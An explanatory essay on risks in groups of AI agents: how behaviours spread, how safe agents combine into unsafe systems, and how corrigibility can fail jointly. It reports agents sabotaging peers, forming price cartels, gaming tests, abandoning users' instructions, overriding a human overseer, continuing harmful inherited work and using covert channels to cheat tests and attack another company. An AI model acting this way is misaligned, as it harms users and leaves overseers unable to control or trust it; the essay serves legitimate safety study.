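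An attacker could exploit this kind of trust without controlling many agents, since a message that looks like an assignment might be enough. Anthropic tested how well agents notice a liar among their peers. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four other agents, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the lies, but nobody warned it that any source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, agents running on Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while those on the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

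Agents don't always give way to each other. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each copy soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a program from the others later wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those runs one agent had first won by force and then undone it.

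A truce is better than sabotage, but agents can still exceed their operators' authority by agreeing to one. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others abandoned their users' instructions. If the three agents had belonged to three different companies, two of those companies would have had an agent that abandoned its task because of a rule the agents had made up.

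This makes deference difficult to fix. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But an agent that sticks to its own task regardless of what its peers want may be more likely to start a turf war. As a caution, Anderson describes a simulated market in which Claude models that Anthropic had trained to resist hostile agents and to run businesses lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

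### Aims held by the group

Groups can also act together towards something that nobody set as a goal. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Keeping prices high became a shared aim, but it also served each agent's own instructions, so no agent had to put the group first.

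Anderson makes the bolder claim that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument, which Anderson says loosely follows an earlier post by Hu and Mallen, has three parts. First, ambitious goals take more resources, so agents that have them are more likely to get stuck alone and look for help (formation). Second, a group member that picks up a new goal has more reason to win others over if the goal is more ambitious, so ambitious goals spread further (drift). Third, when monitoring or chance breaks up rogue groups, the most persistent and best hidden survive, and Anderson expects these to be the most ambitious too (selection). Anderson calls the evidence from July mixed and expects the effect to grow as agents become more capable.

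The first half of the formation step fits what happened, since agents that were stuck did look for others. But they were stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, and their goal of passing a test was modest. Anderson expects that as agents improve, the ones that still get stuck will mostly be those with the most ambitious goals. That would be true only if operators stopped assigning impossible tasks, because better agents would get stuck on those too.

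There is less evidence of drift. As Anderson acknowledges, the group kept to its original purpose of getting past the test, though its methods escalated from notes in a package store to an attack on another company. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected logins and access because these might be useful to the group. But at least one important agent still judged the attack by whether it helped with the test. Wijk and colleagues report that the successor to the board's founder sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's machines were connected to the programs that agents had to break into, and that it seems to have lost interest when they found no connection. The agents' final aim was modest, but that made little difference to Hugging Face.

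The selection step is the weakest. Anderson's example is that agents built another message board after OpenAI wiped the first. But selection requires several groups with different aims, some of which survive and pass those aims on. New agents built the second board, so what carried over was probably the model's tendencies and the setting, rather than a group that had outlasted its rivals. Persistence also does not imply ambition, since the July agents were extremely persistent in pursuing a small goal. They were also hardly covert. Anderson suggests that accounts of such incidents could enter the training data of later models and make them more likely to form groups, but does not expect a large effect.

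A group can also behave worse than its members without adopting a new goal, because it forgets a limit. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy answered a request from a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The researchers based each request on a real case in which an American regulator had acted against a company. In two more tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

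Teams of Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the consultancy proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using rules adapted from Anthropic's published guidelines for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average, partly because they more often refused the job, which earned a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

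The transcripts suggest how this came about. A manager agent split up the task, and the agents that did the financial projections or searched the web rarely considered ethics, because nobody had made it part of their job. Agents with a broader view raised objections by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent devised a way to attract readers by recommending as much misinformation as possible. A second agent approved the plan even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

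These results don't hold for every model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both became more careful, but the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. One scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and the other had trouble following the teamwork instructions. All the models in the study are older than those in the July incidents, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The way teams lost sight of ethics is still a useful warning, because any team that divides its work can leave something out of the instructions it passes on.

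### Is the group itself an agent?

Anderson interprets such cases in two overlapping ways: the group may itself be an agent with worse aims than its members have, or contact with the group may change each member.

The teams that Shen and colleagues studied are closer to the first reading. No agent had to change internally. Those that could see the whole problem kept objecting, but the team produced a worse proposal than one of them would have written alone. Still, calling the team an agent adds little, because the missing instructions and ignored emails already explain the result. Across 90 different teams, shape and size made little difference. But proposals became less ethical when more members had instructions to ignore ethics, so the members' own aims did matter.

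The agent that waited for GO clearly illustrates the second reading. It had decided against an action, but a message from a peer changed its mind. The July group as a whole was too disorganised, and depended too much on a few members, to count as a single agent in any strong sense. Its members often got in each other's way, and activity fell sharply after the main coordinators stopped. The first reading still has some appeal for the group, since the work continued when the founder of the board passed it to a successor.

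Both readings may also overstate the group's role. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may partly have gathered agents that were already willing. The agents were also mostly copies of one model, and copies in the same situation often make the same choice without influencing each other. In one Anthropic experiment, agents playing a repeated game in which they could cooperate or betray each other all switched to betrayal at the same moment.

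What an operator should do depends on which explanation is right. If peers changed the agents, restarting them with empty memories should help. If the fault lies in how a team passes on its instructions, restarting the members won't help until somebody changes those instructions. If copies of a model share the same tendency, fresh copies will do the same thing again. The quick return of OpenAI's message board suggests that the model's tendencies and the setting account for how the group formed. Once it had formed, peers did push some agents further than they had meant to go, but nobody has measured how many of the 700 would have attacked Hugging Face alone.

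## How does behaviour spread through a group of agents?

Agents can pass a behaviour to each other in messages or pick it up from a shared source, such as a file store. A behaviour can also appear in many agents at once without spreading, because they run the same model and meet the same situation. At the invented software company, 60 of the 200 coding agents adopted a package within an hour. They may have recommended it to each other, found it in the file store, or each decided it was the obvious fix for a test that was failing everywhere. Cutting off messages would stop only the recommendations.

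### Messages and the reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. Among agents, R is the average number of new agents that one affected agent goes on to affect. For a group in which all agents are alike, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, give a simple formula:

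R = d × q

Here d is the number of agents an affected agent passes the behaviour to before it recovers or somebody stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour.

Suppose one coding agent starts skipping a security check and tells others about the trick, and one in ten of those it tells copies it. If each affected agent tells eight others, it affects 0.8 of an agent on average, so R is 0.8. The next round adds 0.64, and so on, and the total, including the first agent, approaches 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents. If each affected agent tells 15 others, R is 1.5 and every round is bigger than the last. After five rounds, about 21 agents skip the check, compared with fewer than four when R is 0.8.

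A fault with R above 1 won't necessarily reach every agent. About two in five of these faults would still die out early by chance. Growth also slows as unaffected agents run out. If the agents met at random and none picked up the fault twice, an outbreak that got going would reach a little under 60% of the 200.

In this example, the threshold is ten contacts per agent. With nine, R is 0.9 and a fault affects an average of ten agents in total. With eleven, R is 1.1 and only the size of the group limits the spread. The chance of a fault passing at each contact is the same in both cases, and an operator could easily add the two extra contacts by opening a group chat or letting agents run a little longer.

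An average value of R can mislead, though. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R in simulated groups and found that a few agents did most of the spreading. An operator of such a group might see many faults die out before one spreads widely. Measuring R separately for each team can be just as misleading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example in which R is 0.75 within one kind of agent and 0.45 within another. Both look safe because they are below 1. But if each agent also affected an average of 0.4 agents of the other kind, R for the linked system would be about 1.03.

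Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent also tested how readily an agent continues something harmful that another agent began. They built 20 scenarios and ran each once per condition on four models. On ordinary tasks, the models took the harmful action 0 to 5% of the time. When they inherited another model's half-finished work, in which the harmful step came next, and were told to "Continue", they took it 40 to 95% of the time. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly asked the models to take the same action.

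So an agent that almost never starts harmful work may still join in. But these percentages are not values of q for ordinary messages, because the researchers presented the harmful work as the agent's own recent history, which is harder to question than a suggestion from another agent. They also didn't test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on, and they say their results don't demonstrate a cascade.

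### Shared resources

An agent that leaves a note in a file store doesn't have to know who will read it, or even still be running when they do. In the formula, d then depends on how long the note stays up and how many agents come across it. Shutting down the agent that wrote the note doesn't stop others from reading it. The founder of OpenAI's main message board reached its first readers this way, without contacting any of them. Wu and colleagues also describe a public wiki whose reconstructed page histories contained about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. In some posts, the agents exchanged answers or ways to get around restrictions.

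Operators may give agents a place to exchange information without knowing it. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, using publicly available code. In one, each agent worked in its own *container*, which is meant to keep programs apart, but the containers joined the same network by default. The researchers ran a small service in one container and used a second container to read three newly generated markers from it. They had to supply the first container's address, so the test shows that a path existed, but not that an agent would have found it. A similar set-up that gave each task its own network blocked the transfer.

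Harmful material can affect a group of agents even if no agent wrote it. Anderson points out that agents at an AI company may all work in one code repository, and that many agents elsewhere read the same popular websites. If something in the repository or on one of those websites reliably makes agents misbehave, it can directly affect every agent that reads it. The reproduction number R would then be a poor measure of the danger, because it could be zero while most of the group misbehaved.

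### Conventions and committed minorities

Groups can also settle on a shared behaviour that no agent set out to spread. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five rounds, but nobody told them they belonged to a group, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group.

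Every group settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. A letter that became slightly more common therefore matched more often and became more common still. Agents that had not yet played a game showed no clear preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and groups settled on M more readily than on Q. Testing agents one at a time before the game would not have revealed the groups' tendency to settle on M.

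The researchers then tried to overturn a settled convention by adding a *committed minority*, agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to tip the group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

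The share also depended on which letter the group held, since the letter that groups favoured was harder to dislodge. The Llama 3 groups were also larger than the others, and their agents remembered only three games. The range therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 is over thirty times as robust as Llama 3, but it does rule out a single safe percentage that an operator could apply to every system.

Critics have argued that results like these look no different from models repeating what they learned about such games in training. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that more work is needed. If the models converge because they learned about convergence in training, the group still converges, but the result may not extend to tasks that are nothing like a naming game.

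Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used a task closer to security work. Twelve agents running on a small Llama model decided whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it, and the instructions rewarded them for matching each other. The researchers then replaced some agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert. They used records of the group without attackers to forecast how often the remaining honest agents would dismiss the alert with two, four or five attackers present. The forecasts were 60%, 65% and 68%, each within a percentage point of the observed rate.

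When the researchers replaced the attackers with honest agents, the group's average drifted back towards its old level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. In the naming game, by contrast, a new convention lasts. This is probably because one letter is as good as another, so the group has no reason to change back, whereas an alert comes with evidence that agents keep seeing. However, in all four runs where the researchers removed the attackers without replacing them, the group later slipped back for a time into dismissing most alerts.

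### Ideas that ask to be passed on

A committed minority has to keep promoting a behaviour, but a text with instructions to pass it on can spread without that sustained effort because each agent that follows the instructions also starts spreading it. Computer worms have worked this way for decades, and in 2024 Lee and Tiwari applied the idea to language models, with instructions that copied themselves from one agent to the next. Wu and colleagues describe related work in which an image planted in one simulated agent's memory spread through a population. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, studies the trade-off between stopping such spread and letting agents collaborate.

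Those attacks mostly relied on tricks that made a model or its memory system repeat a text. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether agents could persuade each other in ordinary language. They gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief and a wish to spread it, and let that agent message the others privately. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a deep love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the view that AI should dominate people. To find wording that spread well, the researchers had another model rewrite the text over many generations and kept the most successful versions.

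The harmless beliefs spread widely. Belief in AI supremacy spread to agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not to those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which would have had to convince the rest.

A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and lost their memory after each meeting, except what they had saved in files. When a text asked agents to carry out a particular action, carriers that had saved it in the file that loads at startup passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for carriers that had saved it elsewhere. At 55%, R exceeds 1 once each carrier meets two new agents.

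The message often changed as it spread. In one chain, a creed of American dominance turned into a concern for the stability of the computers the agents ran on. The text kept spreading, but whoever planted it would have gained little. Versions with an instruction to copy them word for word kept their meaning better.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but limited at present. A text that spreads takes a lot of effort to produce and may fail on other models, so it is worthwhile only where an attacker can't reach the target agents more directly. Developers' existing work to stop people from talking models into harmful acts also helps against harmful texts that spread this way. Simple countermeasures can stop the spread too. A paragraph in an agent's instructions warning about ideas that try to spread themselves gave almost complete protection, even when the researchers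 evolved new texts to defeat it. Some warned agents persuaded carriers to delete the text. Agents with work to do spread the text less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. On a simulated social network, the researchers could not produce a text that spread by persuasion alone. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread such texts, but none was very successful.

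The researchers tuned their texts mainly to two models, so other models may have resisted the wording more than the idea. More capable models are not necessarily more resistant, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 in the chain experiment. Once many agents carry a text, an operator has to reset most of them at the same time, or the remaining carriers will spread it to the others again.

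### Influence with nothing to read

A warning helps only if an agent can recognise what it is being warned about. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied influence that has no recognisable signs. A language model can associate a number with an unrelated idea, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. For example, talk of the number 613 makes Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, more likely to answer "lion" when asked about favourite animals.

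Researchers told the first of six agents to love a number linked to a target animal and to spread that love. Each agent then talked only to the next one along. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal. With the most effective number they found, the last agent named the lion 6.3 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. The average across ten numbers linked to lions was 2.1 times as often. The first agent's figures were 65.6 and 20.2, so the influence faded along the chain. By the sixth agent, it was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals tested.

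The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers linked to truthful answers with numbers linked to common misconceptions. The third agent's accuracy on a test of such misconceptions differed by 0.4 percentage points on average between the two. Discussing either kind of number lowered accuracy by more than that, from 78.7% with no such conversation to about 74% for the third agent. The version of *Thought Virus* listed by the ICML conference replaces "viral misalignment" in the title with "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the results better.

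These findings are compatible with those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, who looked for agents that openly took up a goal and recruited others, while Weckbecker and colleagues looked for a slight shift in an agent's answers. An explicit goal can keep its strength over many hops, but it has to appear in the messages, where a filter or a wary agent can spot it. Weckbecker and colleagues infer from their design that a filter should have nothing to detect in a number, and that paraphrasing should not remove the influence because agents already reword the message at each step, but they tested neither defence. The influence also weakens with each hop, and the link between a number and an idea is specific to one model.

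Anderson concludes from the two papers that overt spread is easy to mitigate for now and that subliminal influence would be much harder to filter. That is fair about detection, but nobody has yet shown that subliminal influence can make a capable agent do serious harm.

Neither experiment closely resembles what happened at OpenAI in July. The posts on the message board were openly readable, but many of them addressed a problem the reader already had, so they could spread without instructions to copy them. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not make an agent suspicious of a useful hint. Anderson suggests that Papadopoulos and colleagues may have found weak spread partly because it is hard to invent, for an experiment, an idea that would take hold in a real group.

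### Failing together without contact

Agents that have never communicated can still make the same mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that when all agents run on one model, a single unusual input can make them all fail at once, and that their agreement then looks like a sign of reliability. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect this to matter more if most agents come to run on a few similar models.

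Statisticians have a way to express how much independent judgement such a group contains. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured ρ for agents that answered forecasting questions separately. For copies of the same model it was 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand copies would still be worth less than 1.5 independent forecasters.

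Mixing models has limited benefit. Between different models, ρ was 0.40, so ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. If that holds elsewhere, the problem will grow as models improve. The similarity in errors also weakens the case for Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a model from a different family, though a different model is still better than another copy.

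Isolation does nothing against this kind of failure. It can also look like coordination from outside, which makes it a source of false alarms.

### From small experiments to thousands of agents

Most of these experiments used between six and 48 agents, while about 1,200 joined OpenAI's message board. Some results seem to hold as groups grow. Magistrali and Shani's measurements on 12 agents predicted how groups of 24 and 48 would respond to attackers. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size, and the agents' own leanings tended to matter less, so larger groups were at least as easy to sway. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the effect of size was uneven and varied between models,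 but that groups became predictable above a certain size.

All of this concerns agents that choose between a few fixed options, usually in groups running on a single model. Deployed agents have jobs and long histories, and they don't meet at random. Some of these differences should slow the spread. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, tasks distracted the agents carrying the message, and unrelated posts drowned it out. A larger population raises R if every agent reads the same board, but not if each agent still talks to the same few colleagues.

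Rare faults also become likely in a large group, which small experiments cannot show. If an agent goes wrong unprompted with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one fault in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in 10,000, six agents making 30 decisions each have a less than 2% chance of producing at least one fault, whereas 200 agents making 100 decisions each have an 86% chance. This is why experimenters plant the first fault themselves, and why their results give little information about how often one would arise unprompted.

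Large groups also give an unlikely chain more chances to continue. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the longest chain arose with one of the less susceptible models, given enough agents and time. Low susceptibility in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a large deployment is safe. *The Science of Agent Networks*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists how safety changes with population size, and whether groups shift abruptly at some point, among its open questions. Wu and colleagues propose estimating R separately for each deployment by recording who contacts whom, how often recipients adopt a behaviour, and how quickly they drop it.

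## Does a group of safe agents make a safe system?

A group of agents can be unsafe even if every member would pass a thorough check on its own, so the risk isn't limited to faults that start in one agent and spread. A property *composes* if a whole has it whenever every part has it. Being made of metal composes, but weighing less than a kilogram doesn't, since a machine built from such parts may weigh a tonne. Safety doesn't compose in general either, though it does under some conditions.

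### Two safe agents and a leak

At the invented software company, agent A can read the customer database but can't reach the internet. Agent B can post on public websites but can't open the database. A security team checks each agent for leaks. A passes because it can't send anything out, and B passes because it has nothing secret to send. Then A saves a summary of some customer records in the shared file store, and B finds it while looking for examples for the public documentation and posts it.

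The argument that this can happen has three premises:

1. Leaking customer data takes two powers, reading the data and posting it.
2. A has only the first power and B has only the second, so neither can leak alone.
3. A can pass what it reads to B.

The pair can therefore leak even though each agent passed its check. Stricter checks on A or B wouldn't help, because neither is faulty. The third premise is the easiest to overlook because it describes a connection between the agents, which a check on one agent wouldn't normally cover.

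Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the argument in a general form. Write down every power that matters, and every rule of the form "whoever has all of these powers can also get that one". For a set of powers S, let C(S) be everything reachable from S. To find it, apply every rule whose requirements S meets, add the results to the set, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if C(S) contains nothing forbidden. Here the only rule is that reading and posting together give a leak, so:

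C({read}) = {read}

C({post}) = {post}

C({read, post}) = {read, post, leak}

Neither agent can reach the forbidden item alone, because it is outside both C(A) and C(B), but together they can, because it is inside C(A ∪ B), where A ∪ B is the combined powers of both agents. This completes the proof, and no smaller example exists. The failure also depends on having a rule that requires two or more powers together. If every rule required only one power, anything the pair could reach would trace back to a single starting power, and the agent with that power could have reached it alone.

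Spera acknowledges that the observation is old, since security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. The paper applies it to agents with tools and tries to measure how common such rules are. Of 900 records of tool use from two public collections, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like a travel-booking program that needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. The figure shows that rules with an "and" are common in agents' work, but it doesn't measure how many of them lead to anything forbidden.

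To test a whole group in this model, an operator pools all its powers and computes C once, which is quick. If the whole group passes, so does every smaller group within it, so the company wouldn't have to test each of the 19,900 pairs among its 200 agents. But almost any useful group will fail. Some of the 200 agents have to read confidential data and others have to use the internet, so the pooled set contains both powers. The test treats every power as available to the whole group, so the result would be the same even if A and B had no way to reach each other. To be useful, the test needs rules for who can pass what to whom.

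Powers in this model also only add up, so an extra agent can never make a group safer. In a real group, an extra agent might do so by reviewing everything B wants to post. Some of Spera's further results are unreliable. One theorem is that each added power brings diminishing returns, but in the three-item example the second power adds more than the first, since the first adds only itself and the second also adds the leak. The proof that safety doesn't compose does not depend on that theorem.

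### Leaks that no component has alone

In the database example, somebody passes the secret along. A system can also leak when nobody sends the secret, because an outsider can infer something about secret activity from the system's public behaviour. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, McLean (1994) worked out when protection against this kind of leak still holds after components are combined.

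McLean's systems have a secret side and a public side, each with its own users. A *trace* is a complete record of what goes in and comes out on both sides. Roughly, a system is secure if anything a public user sees could also have occurred with different secret activity. McLean compared four versions of this requirement and three ways to combine two components. The components can run side by side with no link, one can feed the other (a *cascade*), or each can feed the other (*feedback*).

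| Requirement | No link | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability: any secret history could accompany any public history | Composes | Composes | Composes |
| Noninference: a possible trace stays possible if all secret activity is deleted | Composes | Composes | Composes |
| Generalized noninterference: any secret inputs could accompany any public history, though secret outputs may have to change | Composes | Composes | Can fail |
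| Generalized noninference: a possible trace stays possible if secret inputs are deleted, though secret outputs may have to change | Composes | Composes | Can fail |

McLean illustrates the failures with an example from an earlier researcher, McCullough. Two components each receive secret messages and answer them. If a component has answered every message when it is ordered to stop, it chooses at random, with even odds, whether to publish a notice that it had nothing to cancel. If any message is unanswered, it publishes no notice. Suppose each component answers so quickly that no message is ever left waiting. A component on its own then publishes the notice half the time regardless of its secret activity, so the public learns nothing about that activity.

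When the two components are connected so that each one's answer becomes a new message for the other, a single secret message bounces between them indefinitely, and whichever component has it when the order arrives can't publish its notice. The two notices appear together a quarter of the time if no secret message was sent, and never if one was. A malicious program on the secret side can therefore signal to the outside by sending a message or holding it back. Each attempt carries only about a sixth of a bit, but neither component leaked anything on its own.

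Feedback can break secrecy because it rules out combinations of behaviour that the components could show separately, and the secrecy depended on those combinations being possible. For the same reason, nobody can establish secrecy from the record of one run. McLean compares a system that might output anything with one that copies every secret input to the public side a moment later. Any single run of the second system could also have been a run of the first, but only the second reveals the secret inputs.

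These results assume fixed connections and a complete description of everything each component might do. The requirements also ignore probability, and McLean says that the paper doesn't argue for using them. Separability, the requirement that composes best, is very restrictive because it never lets public activity affect secret activity. This rules out even an ordinary confidential log of public requests that the system later sends to its secret users.

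Other work from this tradition has tried to predict which properties still hold when components are combined. Hinton's *Properties and Meta-Properties of Secure Composable Systems*, a University of Toronto technical report, starts from the fact that many secure behaviours become insecure in combination, often for unpredictable reasons. It proposes guidelines for assessing the whole system, including its emergent properties, so that engineers don't have to verify every combination from scratch. A research poster, *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, argues that some security properties can't be understood without considering how the components interact. It notes that some calculations are secure when they run alone but not when others run at the same time.

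The most useful part of this older work for analysing agents is the distinction between a cascade and feedback. Agents form a cascade if each passes its output to the next and nothing returns to an earlier agent. A coding agent and a reviewer that discuss a change form a feedback loop, as do any two agents that read and write the same file store.

### Corrigible agents that stop waiting

The components in McLean's examples follow fixed rules, whereas agents choose what to do, partly based on what they expect other agents to do. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models agents that can always ask a human for supervision, and analyses two special cases. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that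 are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible together.

They build on an existing model of a single agent, which can act, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The agent wants a good outcome but isn't sure whether its action would help or do harm. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human lets good actions through and stops bad ones. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, waiting has a cost, and a confident enough agent would rather decide for itself. When the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve, it waits as long as

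|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Here μ is the value the agent expects from the action, σ is how uncertain it is, and β is how error-prone it thinks the human is. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking when μ is above that range and switches itself off when μ is below it.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the campaigns' values when run alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Since 0.48 is within the limit, each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

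When both are running, they expect the following values, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

In both columns, agent 1 expects more from launching than from waiting. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but it can work out that agent 1 won't, so it launches too. Both override the manager, even though each expects a much better result if both wait. Launching prevents the manager from running the other campaign alone, which the agent expects would lose money.

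Agrawal and colleagues derive a general test from cases like this. The test applies the single-agent limit to what an agent's action would add if the other agent acts anyway. For agent 1, that amount is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Its variance (σ²) is 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. Its expected value is about 0.38, which exceeds the limit, so the agent acts. The agent had been waiting because it was uncertain, and sharing a budget has made it much less uncertain about the difference its own action would make.

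The same test shows when corrigible agents do form a corrigible group. If the joint value is u₁ + u₂, the other agent's contribution is the same whether the first agent waits or acts, so it cancels out. A group of any size is then corrigible if and only if every member is. But a small departure from addition can break this. If two campaigns together earn a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55, which is over the limit.

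The result is a proof about a model, so it shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. The agents in the advertising example were barely corrigible to begin with, at 0.48 against a limit of 0.5, and they believed that the manager made mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting would never be the worse choice, whatever the other agent did. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with several other ways of combining the two values, but have left those results for a longer version of the paper.

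The agents in the model also choose at the same moment and can't communicate. Language-model agents usually can, so they might agree to wait, or one might promise to wait and then act. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems during a crisis. Each country gains 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act, but a country whose system waits while the other acts gains only 2. Both outcomes in which the systems make the same choice are stable, so the result depends on what each system expects of the other. This resembles the Anthropic experiment in which copies of one model each assumed that the others were obstructing it. The example doesn't describe OpenAI's agents in July well, because very few of them considered involving a human at all.

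### When safety does compose

Depending on the kind of safety, a group of safe agents is safe if no rule needs more than one agent's powers, if the components form a cascade and meet one of McLean's requirements, or if the values of the agents' actions add up. Engineers also have a more flexible method, in which each component guarantees its own behaviour on the assumption that the others behave too. In the database example, A could guarantee to mark everything it derives from customer records as confidential, and B could guarantee never to post marked material. If both guarantees hold, customer data can't leak from A through B, even though the pair can both read customer records and post.

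This reasoning is sound, under some technical conditions, for guarantees that something bad will never happen, even when each guarantee depends on the other and the argument can look circular. The first component to break its guarantee would have to do so while all the others had kept theirs, which is the case its guarantee covers. The reasoning doesn't work in general for guarantees that something good will eventually happen. If two agents each promise to send a report once the other has sent one, both can stay silent forever without breaking a promise. McLean adds that a well-known rule of this kind, from Abadi and Lamport, can't be applied directly to the secrecy requirements in the table, because those requirements concern what else could have happened as well as what did.

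So security sometimes composes, but there are reasons to doubt that a group of language-model agents meets the conditions for it.

First, the interfaces are rarely as fixed as they look. At OpenAI, permission to install packages also let agents create folders, and agents in other sandboxes could read the folders' names. Together, these abilities let agents leave messages for one another. In Spera's model this is another rule with an "and" in it, but a check based on the permissions' intended uses would have missed it. C(S) is easy to compute once somebody has listed the rules, but no one can be sure the list is complete when agents can write their own programs and find new uses for ordinary tools.

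Guarantees for AI agents are also weaker than those for ordinary software. Tests can show that a model usually behaves well on the inputs the testers tried, but in a group, much of its input comes from other agents. In the experiments at Tencent, models that rarely took a harmful step on ordinary tasks did so far more often when they inherited half-finished work that led up to it. A guarantee based on testing an agent alone may therefore fail in the situations that a group creates. In the database example, A might describe a customer's complaint in its own words and leave out the confidential mark. B would then post the description without breaking its own guarantee.

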